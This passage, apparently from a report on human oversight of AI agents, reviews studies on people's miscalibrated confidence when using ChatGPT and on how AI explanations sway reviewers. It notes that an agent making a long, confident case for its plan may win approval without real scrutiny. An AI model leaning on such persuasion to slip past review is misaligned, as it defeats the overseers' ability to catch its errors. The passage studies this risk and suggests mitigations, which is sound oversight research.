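The confidence of people using ChatGPT was also a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong. In the second study, they rated their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked from the same person, that person would on average have been more confident in the right one 62% of the time, compared with 61% for people working without AI. In the first study, the researchers classed 59% of participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT, which meant copying in the questions without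 critically assessing its answers.

Choosing more skilled reviewers might not help much. Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI, although the lowest scorers in the first study still overestimated themselves by 4.5 points and the highest scorers by 1.7. They base this conclusion on a statistical model in which people using AI were too optimistic at every level of skill, but their estimates did not rise too slowly with skill. People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated themselves slightly more, with correlations of about .2.

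These results come from one kind of logic problem and an old model. People also don't always overrate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they underestimated them by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and the differences between people who had used AI and people who had not were small enough to be due to chance.

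How an agent presents a decision may affect how well a person reviews it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and this continued after the system was gone. An agent that makes a long, confident case for its plan may therefore get approval without much scrutiny.

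Koch cites research by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's judgement of their own knowledge when the explanations showed how the person's reasoning differed from the model's. Koch also recommends having people make their own prediction before they see the AI system's reasoning. A reviewer who has already written down an answer can at least notice when the agent's differs.

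The logic problems were a hard test for human reviewers because people had no information that ChatGPT lacked. Reviewers at work often have such information. Sun and colleagues also found that people and models tend to be unsure about different questions. In the deleted accounts example, the manager may know what "inactive" means in her company, and she has the authority to approve the deletion. She can settle both matters without being better calibrated than the agent or better at its job. But if the agent asks her to find a mistake in 2,000 lines of code, she may be no better at finding it than the agent was.
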